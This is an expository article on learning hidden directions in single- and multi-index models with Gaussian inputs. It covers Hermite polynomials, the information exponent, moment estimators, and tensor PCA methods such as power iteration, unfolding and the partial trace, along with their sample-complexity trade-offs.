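# Learning hidden directions with tensors, moments and gradient descent

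## What does it mean to learn a hidden direction?

A single-index model is a model of data in which the label depends on a long list of input numbers only through one weighted sum of them. Write the input as a vector x with d coordinates, and the weights as a vector w of length one. Then

y = σ(w·x) + noise,

where w·x is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) and σ, the *link function*, turns that single number into the label. The vector w is the hidden direction. A learner gets n examples of x and y and has to work out w. Often σ is unknown too, but that is the smaller problem. Once w is in hand, σ is a curve in one variable, and fitting a curve takes a number of examples that does not grow with d.

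Most of the theory assumes x is standard Gaussian, meaning that each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the same in every direction, so the projection z = w·x is also standard Gaussian whichever way w points, and w can be learned only from how the labels vary with the inputs. The noise need not be additive. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) allows any random label whose distribution depends on x only through w·x, including labels with randomly flipped signs.

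The usual example is phase retrieval, with σ(z) = z². Detectors in X-ray crystallography and astronomy record the intensity of a wave but not its phase. The task is to reconstruct the signal from these squared measurements. The directions w and −w produce identical labels, so finding w means finding it up to sign.

A multi-index model has a few hidden directions instead of one:

y = g(w₁·x, …, w_r·x) + noise,

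with r small and d large. Nobody can recover the individual directions in general, as Dudeja and Hsu (2018), in *Learning Single-Index Models in Gaussian Space*, point out. Take the label z₁z₂, the product of two projections. It equals (u₁² − u₂²)/2, where u₁ and u₂ are the sum and difference of z₁ and z₂, each divided by √2. The same data therefore fit two different pairs of directions, and no number of examples will settle which pair is the "true" one. What the data do pin down is the space that the directions span, the *hidden subspace*.

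*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) lists several members of this family. One is a parity of signs, y = sign(z₁z₂⋯z_r), which is +1 when an even number of the projections are negative. Parities are awkward because someone who knows every projection but one still has only an even chance of guessing the label. Another member of the family is a small neural network that computes a weighted sum of terms ρ(v·x), where ρ is a fixed nonlinear function and the weight vectors v all lie in one r-dimensional subspace.

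### Why theorists use these models

Statisticians have studied index models for decades. The recent interest comes from machine learning, where these models have become a test case for *feature learning*, the automatic discovery of low-dimensional structure in high-dimensional data, as Bruna and Hsu (2025) describe in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*. Many practitioners would credit the success of deep networks to something like this. Older techniques such as kernel methods use a representation fixed in advance, and training only adjusts how to combine its parts. In a multi-index model, the useful representation is just a few linear projections, and one can check exactly whether an algorithm has found it.

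Learning the hidden direction can take far fewer examples than using a fixed representation. Suppose the label is σ(w·x) with no noise. According to *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019), gradient descent on a single neuron learns this target from about d log d examples, under some technical conditions on σ. Given between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, a kernel method that treats all directions alike misses the whole part of σ above degree ℓ. It cannot concentrate on w, so to learn a cubic it must estimate the cubic terms in all directions. There are about d³/6 of these, or 167 million for d = 1,000. For some other choices of σ, gradient descent needs much more data than d log d, and much of the theory is about how much more.

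Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, note that a wide two-layer network can approximate any multi-index target, and that any such network with bounded output weights is close to a multi-index model with a bounded number of directions. Multi-index models leave out depth, which lets real networks build features out of other features. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) is an attempt to restore depth by chaining single-index stages into a target that shallow networks cannot learn efficiently.

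### Overlap and weak recovery

The natural measure of progress is the *overlap* m, the inner product of the current estimate and the true direction, both of length one. The overlap is 1 when the estimate equals the true direction and 0 when the two are perpendicular.

In high dimension, a random guess is almost always nearly perpendicular to the hidden direction w. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and a random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared overlap with w is 1/d on average. The typical overlap is then about 1/√d, which is 0.03 for d = 1,000 and 0.01 for d = 10,000. Guessing repeatedly does not help much, because the chance that a random direction has overlap at least m is below e^(−dm²/2). For d = 1,000, an overlap of at least one half turns up less than once in 10⁵⁴ tries.

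This is why theorists single out *weak recovery*, which means reaching an overlap that stays above some fixed positive constant, say 0.1, however large d becomes. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed that online SGD needs at most on the order of d further examples to go from weak recovery to an overlap near 1. For all but the easiest link functions, it uses nearly all its examples to reach weak recovery.

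Phase retrieval has a sharp threshold for weak recovery. In *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, Mondelli and Montanari (2017) proved that for real signals and vanishing noise, the threshold is n/d = 1/2 as n and d grow with their ratio fixed. No estimator does meaningfully better than a random guess below this ratio, but above it a fast method succeeds by taking the leading eigenvector of a d × d matrix built from the data. For 1,000 unknowns, the threshold is therefore roughly 500 measurements. Fewer measurements than unknowns can be enough because weak recovery requires only a positive correlation with the hidden direction. With a linear link, y = w·x + noise, any positive ratio n/d is enough.

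### Hermite polynomials, and what a bad start costs

How badly a nearly perpendicular start hurts depends on the link function, and Hermite polynomials are the tool that makes the dependence visible. The first four are

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z.

The Hermite polynomials He_k are orthogonal for a standard Gaussian z, meaning that the average of He_j(z)·He_k(z) is 0 when j and k differ. When they are equal, the average is k!, and many papers divide He_k by √k! to make it 1. Any reasonable link function is a sum of Hermite polynomials with coefficients c_k. For instance, z² = He₂ + 1 and z³ = He₃ + 3He₁.

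Hermite polynomials of different degrees remain orthogonal when applied along two different directions, and most of the theory relies on this. If u and w are unit vectors with overlap m, and x is standard Gaussian, then the average of He_j(u·x)·He_k(w·x) is still 0 for j ≠ k, and it is k!·m^k for j = k.

Now suppose the learner knows σ, guesses a direction u, and measures the average squared error between σ(u·x) and the noiseless label σ(w·x). Expanding the square and applying the identity term by term gives

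loss = 2 Σ_k c_k² k! (1 − m^k).

The loss is a function on a sphere in d dimensions, but it depends only on one number, m. The table gives the loss for three links. The last column gives the slope of the loss in m at a typical random start for d = 1,000, where m is about 0.032.

| Link σ(z) | Hermite form | Loss at overlap m | Slope at a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | He₃ + 3He₁ | 18(1 − m) + 12(1 − m³) | −18 |
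| z² | He₂ + 1 | 4(1 − m²) | −0.25 |
| z³ − 3z | He₃ | 12(1 − m³) | −0.036 |

Subtracting 3z from z³ makes the loss 500 times flatter near the start. The flatness depends on the degree of the link's lowest non-constant Hermite term, called the *information exponent*. When that degree is 3, the loss of a random guess is within one part in 30,000 of the loss of a guess perpendicular to the hidden direction.

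The slope of the loss matters because most practical algorithms follow it. The gradient of a loss is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same, but computes the gradient from one example or a small batch instead of the whole data set. Each step takes little computation but is noisy. In one-pass SGD, each example is used for only one step.

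A learner can't compute the exact loss in the table, only an average over n examples. Bruna and Hsu put the resulting error in the gradient at about √(d/n), which is about 0.3 with ten examples per dimension. Ignoring constants, the signal for z³ is well above this error, the signal for z² is about equal to it, and the signal for z³ − 3z is about nine times smaller than it. Both of the weaker signals shrink further as d grows.

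### Tensors

The powers m^k can also be understood in terms of tensors. A tensor of order k is an array of numbers with k indices. A vector has order 1, a matrix has order 2, and an order-3 tensor is a cube of numbers with d³ entries, or a billion when d = 1,000.

The simplest tensors are the rank-one tensors, which come from a single vector. The tensor w⊗w⊗w has entry w_i·w_j·w_l in position (i, j, l). For w = (0.6, 0.8), its eight entries are 0.216 where all three indices are 1, 0.512 where all three are 2, and 0.288 or 0.384 elsewhere. Multiplying each entry by u_i·u_j·u_l and adding the results gives (u·w)³, the cube of the overlap. The degree-3 part of the loss above is this sum, up to constants. Learning w from a cubic link is therefore nearly the same problem as extracting w from a noisy copy of w⊗w⊗w, which is why tensor algorithms are relevant to learning hidden directions.

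### The baseline: try every direction

With unlimited computing time, hidden directions would be easy to find. We could lay a grid on the sphere so fine that every direction lies within distance δ of some grid point, score each grid point by how well it accounts for the labels, and keep the best.

This search takes surprisingly little data. A grid of (3/δ)^d directions is enough to cover the sphere. A score averaged over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, and the chance of an error larger than t shrinks roughly like e^(−nt²). For all the scores to be accurate together, nt² has to exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is d·log(3/δ). So for fixed t and δ, the required n is proportional to d. But the search has to score every candidate, so its running time is exponential in d. With d = 1,000 and δ = 1/2, the grid has 6^1000 points, or about 10⁷⁷⁸.

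Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They score a candidate u by averaging a function of the label times a Hermite polynomial of u·x. By the identity above, the expected score is proportional to (u·w)^k. Their estimate is the direction whose predicted scores best match the measured ones across the grid. It reaches a squared overlap of 1 − ε² from about d/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the signal strength. For r hidden directions, Bruna and Hsu give dr/ε².

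One cannot do much better than this. The unknown direction consists of about d numbers, and *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (2025) proves, under a regularity assumption on the link, that any algorithm needs at least on the order of d examples to recover it.

The open question is therefore how many examples *fast* algorithms need. An algorithm is fast if its runtime is polynomial in d, meaning that it grows at most as fast as some fixed power of d. The number of examples a method needs is its *sample complexity*, which theorists also express as a power of d, ignoring constants and often logarithms. For d = 1,000, d^(3/2) is about 32,000 and d² is a million. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis*, Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz (2026) describe the general pattern as a computational-statistical gap, a range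 of sample sizes in which the data determine the answer but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it.

Phase retrieval with vanishing noise has no such gap, since Mondelli and Montanari's eigenvector method works at the threshold of d/2 measurements. But when Montanari and Wang trained a single neuron by gradient descent from random starts, in dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000, it needed about 6d measurements to succeed, twelve times the threshold. They counted a run as a success when the overlap with the hidden direction passed 1/2.

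For other links, polynomial-time methods seem to need about d times as many examples as exhaustive search. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give the example σ(z) = z²e^(−z²), a smooth curve with two humps. Exhaustive search would learn the hidden direction from on the order of d examples. Their lower bounds, which cover two broad classes of algorithms, suggest that a polynomial-time method needs about d².

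## How do averages of the data reveal the direction?

The method of moments estimates unknown quantities by averaging products of the data, then solving for the values that would produce those averages. Pearson used it in 1894 on numbers drawn from a mixture of two bell curves, without knowing which curve each number came from. The averages of X, X², X³ and so on depend in a known way on the two means, the two variances and the mixing proportions, and the first six averages determine all of these, as Janzamin, Ge and colleagues (2019) recount in *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors*. When each data point is a vector x with d coordinates, averaging each coordinate over the data gives a vector, averaging products of two coordinates gives a d × d matrix, and averaging products of three gives an order-3 tensor.

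In an index model the average has to include the label, since Gaussian inputs alone carry no information about w.

### Averaging y·x

The simplest choice is to multiply each input by its label and average:

v = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i.

Any coordinate of x perpendicular to w is independent of the label and has mean zero, so it contributes nothing on average. What remains points along w, with length E[z·σ(z)], where E denotes the average over the distribution and z = w·x. Stein's lemma gives this length a meaning. For a standard Gaussian z and a smooth σ that does not grow too fast,

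E[z·σ(z)] = E[σ′(z)].

The proof uses one integration by parts. The Gaussian density φ satisfies φ′(z) = −zφ(z), so the integral of zσφ equals minus the integral of σφ′, which equals the integral of σ′φ. The expected value of v is therefore w times the mean slope of the link.

An increasing link always has a positive mean slope, so this estimator works even when the link's exact form is unknown. With Gaussian inputs, ordinary linear regression also returns roughly v, so it recovers the right direction even though its predictions are wrong when the link is nonlinear.

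Each term y_i x_i has a squared length of about d, nearly all of it noise, and averaging n terms divides the squared length of the noise by n. Bruna and Hsu put the squared error, relative to the squared signal, at about d/n. For one-bit measurements, where y is the sign of z, the signal has length E|z| ≈ 0.80. With d = 1,000, the overlap between v and w is about 0.62 for 1,000 examples and 0.93 for 10,000. Flipping a random quarter of the labels halves the signal, so reaching the same overlap takes four times as many examples.

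### Averaging y(xxᵀ − I)

Phase retrieval breaks this estimator. The slope of z² is 2z, which averages to zero. More concretely, x and −x have the same label, so their contributions cancel. Products of two coordinates do not change sign when x does, which suggests the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ y_i (x_i x_iᵀ − I),

where I is the identity matrix. Applying Stein's lemma twice gives its expected value, E[σ″(z)]·wwᵀ. This matrix has one eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, namely w, and the eigenvalue is the mean curvature of the link. For z² it is 2. Statisticians call the leading eigenvectors of M the *principal Hessian directions*, after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

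"Leading" has to mean largest in absolute value, because the eigenvalue along w can be negative. Suppose the label is 1 when z lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. The eigenvalue along w is then −0.48, because inputs with label 1 are less spread out along w than in other directions. Without the −I term, every eigenvalue would rise by the average label, 0.68, and the eigenvalue along w would be the smallest in absolute value instead of the largest.

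According to Bruna and Hsu, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for an accurate estimate when the mean curvature is not zero. Mondelli and Montanari's eigenvector method for phase retrieval uses the same matrix but replaces the label with a function of it.

The matrix can also recover several directions at once. For y = z₁z₂, the expected value of M has eigenvalues 1 and −1, whose eigenvectors span the hidden subspace. But the matrix can miss directions. For y = z₁² + z₂³ − 3z₂, the expected value of M contains only the first direction.

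### A link that defeats both

Now take y = z³ − 3z with a single hidden direction. The slope, 3z² − 3, averages to 3 − 3 = 0, and the curvature, 6z, also averages to 0. Apart from sampling noise, v and M therefore contain no information about w, even though z completely determines the label. Inputs with z between 0 and √3 have negative labels, as low as −2 at z = 1, and pull the average of y·x away from w. Inputs with z above √3 are rarer, but their positive labels grow quickly enough to cancel that pull exactly.

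The third derivative is 6 everywhere, so averaging products of three coordinates should work. The right generalisation of xxᵀ − I is the Hermite tensor He₃(x). Its entry in position (i, j, l) is

- x_i x_j x_l when the three indices differ,
- (x_i² − 1)x_j when two of them are equal to i and the other is j,
- x_i³ − 3x_i when all three are i.

The subtracted terms in He₃(x) remove the effect of lower-degree dependence from the average. For example, with the linear label y = z, the average of y·x⊗x⊗x is nonzero, but the average of y·He₃(x) is zero.

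Three applications of Stein's lemma then give

E[y·He₃(x)] = E[σ‴(z)]·w⊗w⊗w = 6·w⊗w⊗w.

For w = (0.6, 0.8), the entries in positions (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) are 1.296 and 3.072. The cube root of 3.072/1.296 is 4/3, which equals 0.8/0.6, so these two entries determine w. They also determine its sign, whereas M has the same expected value for w and −w.

### The information exponent

The pattern continues at every order. The order-k Hermite tensor He_k(x) is the array of all k-th partial derivatives of the d-dimensional Gaussian density, divided by the density and multiplied by (−1)^k. Multiplying its entries by the matching products of coordinates of a unit vector u, and summing, gives He_k(u·x). The orthogonality of Hermite polynomials then leads to

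E[y·He_k(x)] = E[σ(z)·He_k(z)]·w⊗…⊗w, with k copies of w.

The information exponent p is the degree of the link's lowest non-constant Hermite term. It is therefore the smallest k ≥ 1 for which E[σ(z)·He_k(z)] is not zero, and all averages of lower order have mean zero. The table gives this expectation for the first three orders.

| Link σ(z) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
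| ReLU, max(0, z) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| \|z\| | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 2 |
| z² | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| z³ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| z³ − 3z | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| He_k(z), k ≥ 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | k |

Ben Arous and colleagues introduced the name and defined the exponent through the loss rather than the link. Their exponent is the degree of the first non-zero term in the expansion of the expected loss in powers of the overlap m around m = 0. The two definitions agree for a learner who knows σ and minimises squared error, but they can differ when the learner fits the wrong link. For example, if the labels are z² − 1 and the learner fits a linear function, the expected loss is the same in every direction, so gradient descent gets no information about the hidden direction.

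The exponent describes how the required number of examples grows with d, but it can be a poor guide to the number needed at a particular d. For example, the links z³ and z³ − 2.9z both have exponent 1. Because z³ − 2.9z has a mean slope of only 0.1, the average of y·x needs about 600,000 examples at d = 1,000 before its signal is as long as its noise, compared with about 1,700 for z³.

The exponent can also be infinite. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues give the example y = zξ, where ξ is independent Gaussian noise. The label averages to zero at every value of z, so the average of y times any function of x is zero, whatever w is. But squaring the labels first turns the problem into noisy phase retrieval.

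### From Brillinger to Dudeja and Hsu

Brillinger studied the average of y·x in 1982. In 1991 Li proposed *sliced inverse regression*, which is based on the distribution of x given y instead of y given x. One sorts the examples by label, cuts them into slices and averages the inputs within each slice. Up to sampling error, every slice average lies in the hidden subspace. This also fails for phase retrieval, since a given label is equally likely to come from z = √y and z = −√y, but comparing the average of xxᵀ in each slice with the identity I still reveals the direction. Slicing is an early form of transforming the labels, and it works even for z³ − 3z, because a label above 2 can come only from a projection above 2.

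The matrix M comes from *On Principal Hessian Directions for Data Visualization and Dimension Reduction* (Li, 1992). New software had made it easy to plot projections of high-dimensional data, but there was little guidance on which ones to plot, and the paper aimed to provide it.

Dudeja and Hsu extended these estimators to every order in 2018. They called the information exponent the "order of degeneracy", two years before it got its present name. Their method scores a candidate direction u by

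F(u) = (1/n) Σ y_i He_p(u·x_i),

whose expected value is proportional to (u·w)^p. If the labels have mean zero, the expected gradient of this score points along w or −w from any starting point. Only its length depends on the overlap: it is proportional to m^(p−1). Two steps are therefore enough:

1. Split the examples into halves and draw a random unit vector u₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at u₀ on the first half, and rescale it to length one to get u₁.
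3. Compute the gradient at u₁ on the second half, and rescale it to get the final estimate.

Almost all the examples are needed for the step from u₀ to u₁. At a random start the overlap m is about 1/√d, so the gradient signal is about d^(−(p−1)/2), while the sampling error is about √(d/n). The signal exceeds the error once n is above about d^p, up to logarithmic factors, which is a billion examples for p = 3 and d = 1,000. With that many examples, u₁ has an overlap of at least 1/2, so the signal no longer shrinks with d, and the next step reduces the error to about √(d/n).

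The learner may not know p, so Dudeja and Hsu run the procedure for every degree up to a cap and keep the direction with the strongest score on held-out data. The cap comes from the smoothness of the link, because a link can keep all its variation in high degrees only if its curvature is large relative to its slope. If the average squared slope is at least μ and the average squared curvature is at most R², then some degree no higher than 2R²/μ has a usable signal. For z³ − 3z, the cap is 4.

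The d^p sample requirement is not the best possible. For phase retrieval it gives d² samples, while the eigenvector of a matrix like M needs only about d. Dudeja and Hsu thought that the power of d came from the flat region around the random start, not from a lack of information in the data, and asked whether transforming the labels could remove it.

### A signal in a noisy tensor

All these estimators start from the same object, the empirical Hermite tensor

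T = (1/n) Σ y_i He_p(x_i),

which is v when p = 1 and M when p = 2. Its expected value is a multiple of w⊗…⊗w, so what the learner has is a rank-one tensor plus sampling noise, and the task is to get w out of it. Gradient descent faces the same task. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, point out that when the link is He_p, the correlation between the labels and the outputs of a neuron with weights u is exactly the tensor T contracted with p copies of u. Training the neuron to maximise this correlation means searching for the direction in which T is largest.

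Statisticians had already studied a cleaner version of the problem, *tensor PCA*. There the data are a single tensor,

w⊗…⊗w + Z/√n,

and every entry of Z is an independent standard Gaussian. The entries of T, with the link scaled so that its signal is also exactly w⊗…⊗w, have noise of the same order, 1/√n. For p = 3, d = 1,000 and n = 32,000 (about d^(3/2)), the noise in a typical entry is of order 0.006 and the signal is about 0.00003. No single entry says anything about w. The signal shows up only when an algorithm combines a great many of the billion entries.

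The match suggests running tensor PCA algorithms on T, but Damian, Nichani and colleagues call the connection a heuristic, because the noise in T has a different structure. The noise entries cannot be independent, since in the example above T has about 167 million distinct entries, computed from inputs that contain only 32 million random numbers.

The correlations make the noise much larger in some directions than independent noise would be. A unit vector's score is the result of contracting T with three copies of it. For the unit vector along an input x_i, that input alone contributes about y_i·d^(3/2)/n to the score, because x_i has length about √d. At n = d^(3/2) this is about y_i, while w scores 1. If the link is z³ − 3z, scaling the signal to w⊗w⊗w makes the label (z³ − 3z)/6. About 300 of the 32,000 labels are then above 1, and the largest is usually about 9, so hundreds of inputs score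 higher than w. With independent Gaussian noise, the highest score from noise alone is of order √(d/n), or 0.18. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues note that the largest noise score grows with the dimension as d^(p/2) for the Hermite tensor and as √d for tensor PCA.

A guarantee for tensor PCA therefore does not automatically apply to index models. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues proved that a tensor algorithm recovers w from single-index data, but their main technical difficulty was the heavy-tailed, correlated noise, which they needed a separate argument to control.

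## How is a direction extracted from a noisy tensor?

Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, introduced tensor PCA as an extension of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the strongest direction in a noisy matrix. The data are the array

T = w⊗…⊗w + Z/√n,

with k indices and independent Gaussian noise Z. For an index model, k corresponds to the information exponent p.

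The number n acts as a sample size, because averaging n separate tensors, each equal to w⊗…⊗w plus noise of variance 1, gives an array with the same distribution as T. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025) sets up the problem with separate tensors. Montanari and Richard instead hold the noise fixed and vary the signal strength. Up to constants, their signal-to-noise ratio is √(n/d).

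Without a limit on computing time, about d samples are enough. The score of a unit vector u is T contracted with k copies of u. The signal adds m^k to this score, so w scores about 1. For k = 3 and large d, Montanari and Richard calculated that noise alone can produce a score of at most about 1.66·√(d/n), which is less than 1 once n passes 2.7d. Beyond that point, part of the highest score must come from the signal, so the vector with that score must overlap with w. Montanari and Richard also proved that no method recovers w accurately from fewer than about d/10 samples.

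Finding the highest-scoring vector is the hard part, because maximising a cubic polynomial over the sphere is NP-hard in the worst case and a grid search takes time exponential in d.

### Power iteration

The textbook way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix is to multiply a vector by the matrix, rescale it, and repeat. The tensor version for k = 3 uses two copies of the vector at each multiplication:

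1. Draw a random unit vector u.
2. Compute the vector whose i-th coordinate is Σ T_{ijl}·u_j·u_l, summed over j and l.
3. Rescale this vector to length one, use it as the new u, and go back to step 2.

For larger k, step 2 uses k − 1 copies of u. If T is symmetric, the vector in step 2 points along the gradient of the score, so power iteration is gradient ascent with an infinite step size.

Each copy of u multiplies the signal by m, so after step 2 the signal is m^(k−1)·w. The noise is a vector of d independent Gaussians of variance 1/n, and its length is about √(d/n). While the noise is the longer of the two, rescaling amounts to dividing by √(d/n), and the overlap changes by

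m → m^(k−1)·√(n/d).

The overlap grows only if the right-hand side is larger than m, which means m^(k−2) > √(d/n). A random start has m of about 1/√d, so the condition becomes n > d^(k−1).

For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the threshold is a million samples. With four million, each step roughly squares the overlap and multiplies it by 63, so the overlap grows from 0.032 to 0.063, then to 0.25 and 0.97. With 63,000 samples, the multiplier is only 8, so the signal contributes an overlap of 0.008 after one step from a random start. The noise has a larger overlap with w by chance, about 0.03, so the iteration makes no progress.

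This calculation treats the noise as new at every step, but each step uses the same Z, so u depends on Z after the first step. Montanari and Richard could prove success from a random start only for n above about d^k, and proposed d^(k−1) as a heuristic threshold. *Power Iteration for Tensor PCA* (2020) later proved that the iteration converges when the initial value of m^(k−2) is much larger than √(d/n), which matches the heuristic.

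Montanari and Richard also studied *approximate message passing* (AMP), a version of power iteration that subtracts a correction at each step to cancel the dependence on past noise. Its overlap follows an exact recursion as d grows. If n is a fixed multiple of d, AMP from a random start stays nearly perpendicular to w for any fixed number of steps. But if side information provides a start with overlap 0.41, AMP reaches an overlap of 0.9 with about 2.4d samples for k = 3. Iterative methods can therefore work with nearly as little data as exhaustive search if something else supplies such a start.

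### Spurious maxima near the equator

The *equator* is the set of directions perpendicular to w. A random start lies close to it, where the signal m^k is almost flat and the shape of the score comes from the noise. The noise has many local maxima, and a method that only increases the score can stop at any of them.

In *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017) derived a formula for the expected number of local maxima. For k = 3, it gives about e^(0.013d) near the equator, to leading exponential order, or roughly half a million for d = 1,000 and 10⁵⁷ for d = 10,000. There are far more points where the gradient vanishes, about 2^(d/2), but nearly all are saddles, from which some direction still leads uphill.

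When the signal is strong enough, all of these maxima lie in a band around the equator, except those very close to w. For k = 3, the band extends to an overlap of about √(d/n). A random start has an overlap of about 1/√d, so it lies outside the band only if n exceeds about d². For general k, the same comparison gives d^(k−1), which is also the threshold for power iteration. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues present this match as a heuristic, because counting maxima does not prove that an algorithm ends up at one.

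They also counted the average number of maxima, which a few unusual tensors could inflate. Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues (*Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models*, 2018) used methods from statistical physics to calculate the typical number. They found that for k ≥ 3 the band narrows as the signal grows but does not disappear at any fixed ratio n/d. The band persists because the slope and curvature of m^k are both zero at m = 0, so the signal leaves maxima on the equator unchanged. A signal of the form m² has curvature there, and removes all of these maxima when it is strong enough.

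### Unfolding

Unfolding avoids this landscape by turning the tensor into a matrix, whose leading direction is easy to compute. For k = 3, the d³ entries form a matrix A with d rows and d² columns, with T_{ijl} in row i and the column for the pair (j, l). The signal becomes the rank-one matrix w(w⊗w)ᵀ.

At first sight this brings no gain. The noise in A can stretch a unit vector by a factor of about d/√n and the signal stretches it by 1, so the signal seems to need n above d². But the noise stretches all d directions on the row side by almost the same factor, and a uniform stretch does not hide w. This is visible in the d × d matrix

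AAᵀ ≈ wwᵀ + (d²/n)·I + fluctuations.

Entry (i, j) of AAᵀ is the inner product of rows i and j of A. For two different rows, the noise in this inner product is a sum of d² independent terms with mean zero, and its typical size is d/n. A symmetric d × d matrix with random entries of that size has eigenvalues up to about 2√d·(d/n), or 2d^(3/2)/n. The term (d²/n)·I is much larger, but it raises every eigenvalue equally and does not change the eigenvectors. The signal therefore only has to exceed the fluctuations, and n of about d^(3/2) is enough.

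Each entry of AAᵀ is mostly noise. With d = 1,000 and n = 32,000, a typical w_i·w_j is 0.001 and the noise in it is 0.03. The leading eigenvector can still correlate with w because it combines half a million entries. By the standard formula for a rank-one signal in a symmetric random matrix, its overlap with w in the limit of large d is zero until n passes d^(3/2), and √(1 − d³/n²) after that. The formula gives an overlap of 0.87 with 63,000 samples, a sample size at which power iteration from a random start fails.

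For k = 4, the natural matrix is d² × d², and the signal stands out from the noise once n exceeds d². The leading singular vector is then a noisy copy of w⊗w. Montanari and Richard reshape it into a d × d matrix and take the leading singular vector again. If the first vector has any constant overlap with w⊗w, the overlap of the second with w tends to 1. This is because the remaining noise has entries of size about 1/d, so it can stretch a unit vector to a length of at most about 2/√d, which vanishes as d grows.

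In general, unfolding needs about d^(k/2) samples. Montanari and Richard proved this for even k with independent noise and conjectured it for odd k and for symmetric noise. For k = 3 with symmetric noise, their proof required at least d² samples, though their simulations supported d^(3/2). According to Das and Schramm's *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* (2026), Hopkins, Shi and Steurer closed the gap for odd k in 2015 with a variant of unfolding.

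### The partial trace

A still simpler method adds up the entries of T in which two indices agree. For k = 3, this gives the vector

v_i = Σ_j T_{ijj}.

The signal contributes w_i·Σ_j w_j², which is w_i because w has length one. The noise in each coordinate is a sum of d independent Gaussians of variance 1/n, so the noise vector as a whole has length d/√n. The overlap of v with w is therefore about

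1/√(1 + d²/n),

and v is a good estimate only when n reaches about d². With n = d^(3/2), the noise has length d^(1/4), and the overlap is about d^(−1/4).

For d = 1,000 this is 0.18, against 0.03 for a random guess. Power iteration increases the overlap if it starts above √(d/n), which is also d^(−1/4) when n = d^(3/2). If n is c times larger, the overlap of the partial trace rises by a factor √c and the overlap required for power iteration falls by the same factor, so a moderate constant c is enough. With 63,000 samples, the partial trace has an overlap of 0.24, above the required 0.13, and three steps of power iteration raise it to 0.43, 0.82 and 0.98. These figures again treat the noise as new at each step. Anandkumar, Deng, Ge and Mobahi proved in 2017 that combining the partial trace with power iteration works, according to Das and Schramm.

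The partial trace does better than a random start because it averages over all starts. Step 2 of power iteration contracts T with u twice. The average of u·uᵀ over all unit vectors is I/d, so averaging the result of step 2 over all u gives v/d, where v is the partial trace. The signal in step 2 is m²·w, which points along w whatever the sign of m, so the signals from different u add up. The noise points in nearly unrelated directions for different u and largely cancels. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about √d. Gradient descent on a smoothed loss relies on the same averaging.

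The method extends to every k. When k is odd, summing over (k − 1)/2 pairs of indices leaves a vector. Without power iteration, this vector reaches constant overlap with w only at d^((k+1)/2) samples, but at d^(k/2) samples its overlap is d^(−1/4), which is again just enough for power iteration. When k is even, summing over all but one pair leaves a d × d matrix, whose leading eigenvector has constant overlap with w at about d^(k/2) samples.

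The partial trace is also cheap. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, it reads a million of the billion entries. In an index model the learner need not build the tensor at all, because summing He₃(x) over a repeated index gives (|x|² − d − 2)·x, where |x|² is the squared length of x. The partial trace of the empirical Hermite tensor is then

(1/n) Σ y_i (|x_i|² − d − 2) x_i,

a weighted version of the average of y·x. For y = z³ − 3z, its expected value is 6w.

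The table compares the methods, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Samples needed | k = 3, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (exponential time) | d | 1,000 |
| Unfolding | d^(k/2) | 32,000 |
| Partial trace, then power iteration (odd k) | d^(k/2) | 32,000 |
| Partial trace alone (odd k) | d^((k+1)/2) | 1,000,000 |
| Power iteration from a random start | d^(k−1) | 1,000,000 |

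With between 1,000 and 32,000 samples, the tensor determines w, but no known fast method finds it at large d. Das and Schramm describe the claim that no such method exists as a long-standing open conjecture. Lower bounds for several classes of algorithms support it.

### Changes since 2025

The exponent k/2 has not changed, but researchers now know more about what happens near it. Earlier guarantees for general k carried extra logarithmic factors. *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (Li, 2025) removes them for hidden vectors whose coordinates are all ±1/√d. Its algorithm succeeds in polynomial time at n = c·d^(k/2) for any constant c > 0, but the power of d in the running time grows as c shrinks. There is therefore no constant c > 0 below which every polynomial-time method fails.

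Li's algorithm estimates each product w_i·w_j by summing products of tensor entries. In every such product, i and j each appear once and all other indices appear twice, so the unknown signs of the other coordinates cancel. For k = 3, the simplest case is Σ T_{iab}·T_{jab}, summed over a and b, which is the (i, j) entry of the matrix AAᵀ used in unfolding. Li sums over a family of much larger patterns, which helps because the number of suitable patterns grows very quickly with their size.

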